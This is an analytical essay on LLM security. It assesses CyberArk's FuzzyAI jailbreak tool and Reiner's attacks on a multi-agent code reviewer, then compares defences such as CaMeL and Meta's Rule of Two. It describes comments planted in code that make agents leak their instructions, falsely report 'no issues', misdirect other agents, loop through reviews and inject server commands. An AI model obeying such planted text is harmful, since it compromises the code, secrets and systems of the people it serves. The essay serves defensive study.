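Shimony and Dvash's main argument for publishing is that research on jailbreaks was hard to check. They write that many studies tested outdated models or withheld details, and that there was no standard test. Shimony said in the podcast that his team had failed to reproduce many published attacks, and that some of the researchers they contacted admitted they couldn't reproduce them either. A public tool lets anyone repeat a test. The argument is good, and it applies equally to CyberArk's own claim about every major model, which outsiders can't check without the list of models and requests.

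They also hope that developers will find weaknesses before criminals do. In Channel Insider's *CyberArk Launches FuzzyAI to Test AI Models for Security Risks* (2024), Dvash added that new models appear faster than any one team can test them, so a community of users has a better chance of keeping up.

Attackers can download FuzzyAI too. Shimony acknowledged the risk and said the team had built in safeguards to ensure ethical use, but he didn't describe them, and the licence allows anybody to remove them. But most of the methods were already public, and Shahaf reports that criminals were selling unrestricted chatbots before FuzzyAI came out. FuzzyAI mainly offers attackers convenience, as does shimit, CyberArk's program for forging logins.

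The benefit to defenders is less certain than with ordinary software. When a researcher reports a bug in Windows, Microsoft can fix it, and the attack stops working on updated computers. Shimony pointed out that blocking one jailbreak in a language model doesn't prevent new ones. He meant this as a reason to keep testing, but it also weakens the case for publishing, since attackers can use a published method immediately while providers can only partly fix the problem. By February 2025 CyberArk had heard nothing directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic about the tool. Shimony said some providers had blocked one of CyberArk's own methods, but many popular models remained vulnerable to it.

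Publishing the borrowed attacks seems easy to defend, since a determined criminal could find them anyway. It is harder to justify publishing methods that CyberArk invented, unless the developers had time to respond first.

### What guardrails cost

Shimony thinks that better classifiers on users' inputs would stop roughly 95% of jailbreak attempts, and that developers could add them quickly. He gave Nelson the figure as an estimate, without test results to support it.

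Shimony and Dvash estimate that each such filter adds about one second to every query, along with extra computing costs. They don't explain how they got this estimate, and they say there are ways to reduce the delay. Someone chatting with a ministry's website might not mind waiting two more seconds for two filters. But an agent that calls its model ten times to finish a task, running both filters in sequence each time, would take 20 seconds longer.

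Cherp also raised with Shahaf the problem that a model with more and more protections may start refusing ordinary questions. Some of Reiner's rules avoid both problems. For example, a database can check an account's permissions in a tiny fraction of a second, and the check does not require interpreting what the user meant.

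## Reiner's analysis of an AI agent that reviews code

For his April 2025 post *Agents Under Attack*, Reiner built and then attacked an AI system that reviews code. This let him apply the general argument of *AI Treason* to a specific program.

Reiner defines an agent by the model's influence over what the program does next and its power to trigger actions. A chatbot that only displays its answers has neither, while a program that uses a model to sort complaints into queues has only the first.

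His own system has both. It regularly scans a company's repositories, the stores that hold the source code of its projects. When it finds a change, four agents run one after another:

1. The review agent compares the changed code with the company's policies, lists the problems and decides whether the code needs another review.
2. The analysis agent chooses which repository to fix and which problems matter most.
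3. The developer agent rewrites the code.
4. The commit agent saves the new code as a separate version and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that version into the project.

Reiner divided the work so that developers could tune each agent for its task and give it only the permissions it needs.

Reiner built the target himself, so the attacks show what can go wrong in such a system but not how many commercial products have the same faults. He doesn't name the model he used or report any success rates. The instructions he planted were crude, mostly capital letters and claims of great importance, so a newer model might ignore them, but an attacker with better wording could still exploit the design faults.

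### Two ways into the system

An attacker can break into an agent's server as he would into any other. He can then steal the tokens that give the agents access to GitHub, or change the program so that it ignores the model and does what he wants. If he tampers with the software before the company installs it, he can also replace the models. Reiner spends little time on these attacks because they are not new. The usual protections he recommends include monitoring and logging, which were missing from his six rules of 2024.

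The other way to attack the agent is prompt injection. The model's input includes the code under review, so anyone who can propose a change to one repository can add text to that input. An attacker can hide the text in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program.

### What the planted text achieved

In one attack, Reiner used a file with an obvious fault, a hardcoded password, so that the review would find something and all the agents would run. In a comment in the file, Reiner told the developer agent to copy its own instructions into the corrected code, where the attacker could read them. The same method could expose any passwords the developers had put in the model's input.

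Another comment made the review agent report that faulty code had no issues, so the code passed the company's check.

The attacker can write directly only to the review agent, but that agent's output goes to the analysis agent. Reiner used this to make the analysis agent pick a repository that the attacker had no access to. He adds that a second injection might also let the attacker control the content of the "fix".

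He also made the review agent keep asking for another review. Without a limit, the system would continue until it used up its quota of calls to the model. A limit would prevent that, but the attacker could still keep the system from finishing its work.

In the last attack, the commit agent chose a name for the new version of the code, and the program inserted that name into a command on the server. Reiner used planted text to get the agent to choose a name that contained a second command, which the server then ran. An attacker who can run commands this way can also steal the GitHub tokens.

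The table gives the controls that Reiner assigns to each attack, apart from guardrails and adversarial testing, which he recommends against all six.

| Outcome | Design fault | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked instructions or secrets | The program publishes the model's output unchecked | Validate the output |
| Skipped review | The model's verdict alone lets code pass | Use fixed rules for the decision |
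| One agent misleads the next | Agents treat each other's output as trustworthy | Use fixed rules for the decision |
| Changes to a repository the attacker can't reach | The agent can write everywhere, and a model picks the target | Least privilege and fixed rules |
| Exhausted resources | The model decides how long the job runs | Limit the use of resources |
| Commands run on the server | The program puts the model's text into a command | Validate the output |

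The last fault has the most complete fix. The program can reject any name with characters other than letters, digits and hyphens, without checking whether anyone manipulated the model.

The skipped review is harder to prevent. A conventional scanner can find a password in the code, but it can't judge whether the code follows a loosely worded policy, which is why a company would want a language model. The company could run both and never let the model's output override the scanner's. An attacker could then hide only the problems that only the model would have flagged.

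A limit on reviews also works better if it is set per repository. Otherwise one malicious file can use up the whole company's allowance.

### Whose permissions the agent should use

Reiner's commit agent can write to every repository in the company. Suppose there are 200, and a contributor can write to three of them. If the agent uses its own rights, text that the contributor plants in one of the three can lead to changes in any of the 200. If the software limits the agent to the contributor's rights, the planted text can affect only the three repositories the contributor could already change.

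Reiner writes that a system working across many repositories will need access to all of them. The system as a whole does, but a job that fixes one repository needs to write only to that one. With zero standing privilege, the software could grant access to a single repository when the job starts and withdraw it when the job ends. The attacker could then reach one repository instead of three.

Ordinary code has to choose that repository based on where the change occurred. If the analysis agent chooses it, an attacker who misleads the agent also decides where the permission applies.

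The damage also depends on whether a person has to approve the pull request. If so, the attacker has only proposed a malicious change, although the reviewer may trust the program that submitted it. If the company merges the agent's work automatically, the change goes straight into the product.

Using the contributor's permissions is difficult when there is no obvious user, as in Reiner's own system, which runs on a schedule. One scan might find changes by 40 people with different permissions. The software could handle each change separately, but the analysis agent has to compare repositories to decide which problems matter most. The company could let that agent read all 200 repositories and let each job write to only one. An attacker might then get the agents to copy secrets from a private repository into one they can read.

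As with the email assistant, an outsider can gain the access of the person the agent works for. If a senior engineer who can write to 150 repositories asks the agent to review an outsider's proposal, text in the proposal can make the agent misuse the engineer's access to all 150, even if the outsider has none.

### Guardrails and defence in depth

Reiner recommends guardrails against every attack through the model, and he concludes that engineers must build security for models "around them, not within them". A guardrail partly fits that conclusion because it is separate from the model. But it still has to recognise an attack from its wording, which an attacker may be able to disguise.

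He reconciles the two with defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A guardrail can stop crude attacks and alert the company, while permissions limit the damage from attacks that get through.

The layers' combined protection is hard to estimate. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model would obey 20% of all attacks. If these failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. If the model would obey every attack that the filter misses, 10% succeed, so the model's own resistance adds no protection. For attacks that need access to a forbidden repository, a working permission check reduces both figures to zero.

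Reiner doesn't measure how well the layers work, separately or together, so a company with a limited budget can't learn from his post which layer to build first. His other general recommendation, testing the system continuously against known attacks, has the same limits as testing with FuzzyAI.

### Agents as machine identities

Reiner recommends securing credentials with zero standing privilege or a vault, a protected store that releases a credential when a program needs it. This advice is for ordinary break-ins, where an intruder on the server looks for something to steal. Against attacks through the model, he recommends least privilege for only one of the six outcomes and rule-based decisions for three.

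CyberArk gives identity a larger role than Reiner's post does. In *Agentic AI security*, an article on CyberArk's website about a company event, Harvey (2025) writes that every session presented agents as "a new class of identity". CyberArk's new owner, Palo Alto Networks, goes further in *AI agents as both third party risk and insider threat*, which describes identity as the "first and last line of defense". Reiner's post makes no such claim and describes agents as pieces of code running on a server.

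Registering each agent as a machine identity is useful because the company then knows who is responsible for the agent and what it can reach, and can shut off its access quickly. But the company also needs another defence against the skipped review, because that attack requires no stolen credential or excessive permission. The review agent read the code and gave a verdict, as it was supposed to.

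OpenAI draws the same distinction in its guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). The guide explains that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there, and it advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for.

### Designs that restrict what planted text can do

For a general overview of threats to agents, Reiner refers readers to *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. His post leaves open how to build an agent that can read hostile text without letting that text control its actions. Other work from 2025 and 2026 deals more directly with this question.

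*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the strictest answer, which is that an agent must be designed so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they propose agents with narrower jobs.

In one of their patterns, as Willison explains, the agent can trigger tools but never sees the results. For example, it can send the user to a web page but can't read the page. This makes the agent immune to text planted there, but the pattern would be useless for code review, because the agent has to read the code. In a looser pattern, the agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted.

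CaMeL, a design from 2025, also relies on a plan made in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool from using it.

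In Reiner's system, such a plan could require every fix to go to the repository where the change occurred, and no comment in the code could redirect a fix. A comment could still make the agent falsely report "no issues", because the plan has to allow for that answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee.

They also found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their experiment, one agent fetched data about job applicants from a database, a second had the data summarised, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents without changing their plans. But the third received the summary as part of its user's request, so it followed the instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Reiner exploited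 the same weakness between his review and analysis agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, with software that keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. They tested five models, running 949 tasks with planted instructions for each model and design. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the two channels.

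The average combines very different results for different models. Without any of these protections, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1 and never on the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still fail against stronger attacks designed for it.

The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and the channels by another 0.85, or about 14 fewer completed tasks in every 100 attempted.

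Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a company can apply without rebuilding its agents. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

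Reiner's system has all three properties, so by this rule a person should approve its changes. If the company let the system review code but not change it, the system would satisfy the rule. An attacker could still make it approve faulty code, and the harm would depend on how much people relied on its verdict.

### Harm through permitted access

Permissions can keep an agent out of a system, but they can't ensure that it does the right thing in the systems it can access. A code agent needs to write to the repository it is fixing, and can use that permission to add a subtle flaw. An assistant that is allowed to send email can send confidential data to the wrong person. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) uses email as an example of why a company should check where the data in each action came from, as well as whether the system permits that type of action.

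The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved both permitted access and an internal AI tool. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, recounts the attack, based on Binance's report. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a job assignment containing malicious code onto his work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the AI tool to take over two colleagues' machines. One of those machines held a token for deploying software.

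On 29 October, the attackers used the stolen credentials to deploy their own software, and Binance's wallets began sending them money. Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* that the exchange froze about $2.85 billion in assets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Neither report explains how the AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to the others. The attackers may have manipulated the tool's model or used access that the tool already had. The case shows that an attacker can exploit a company's own AI tools, but it is not evidence of a successful prompt injection.

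Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the attack was new in that the victim had AI. The other steps, including the false recruiter, the reuse of credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, were familiar and needed no model. His main advice is to run unknown code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would have stopped the September attack without any change to the AI tool.

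Reiner's advice on credentials also applies to this case. If the deployment permission had existed only while the engineer was deploying something, the attackers would have had less opportunity to use it. They could still have kept their access to his computer and waited until he requested the permission again. Even then, a separate limit on how much money the wallets could send in a few minutes might have reduced the loss.

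Binance says it has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, co-chief executive Yi He said in late November that the exchange had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now limit staff to the information their jobs require. The article does not link the looser permissions to the theft.
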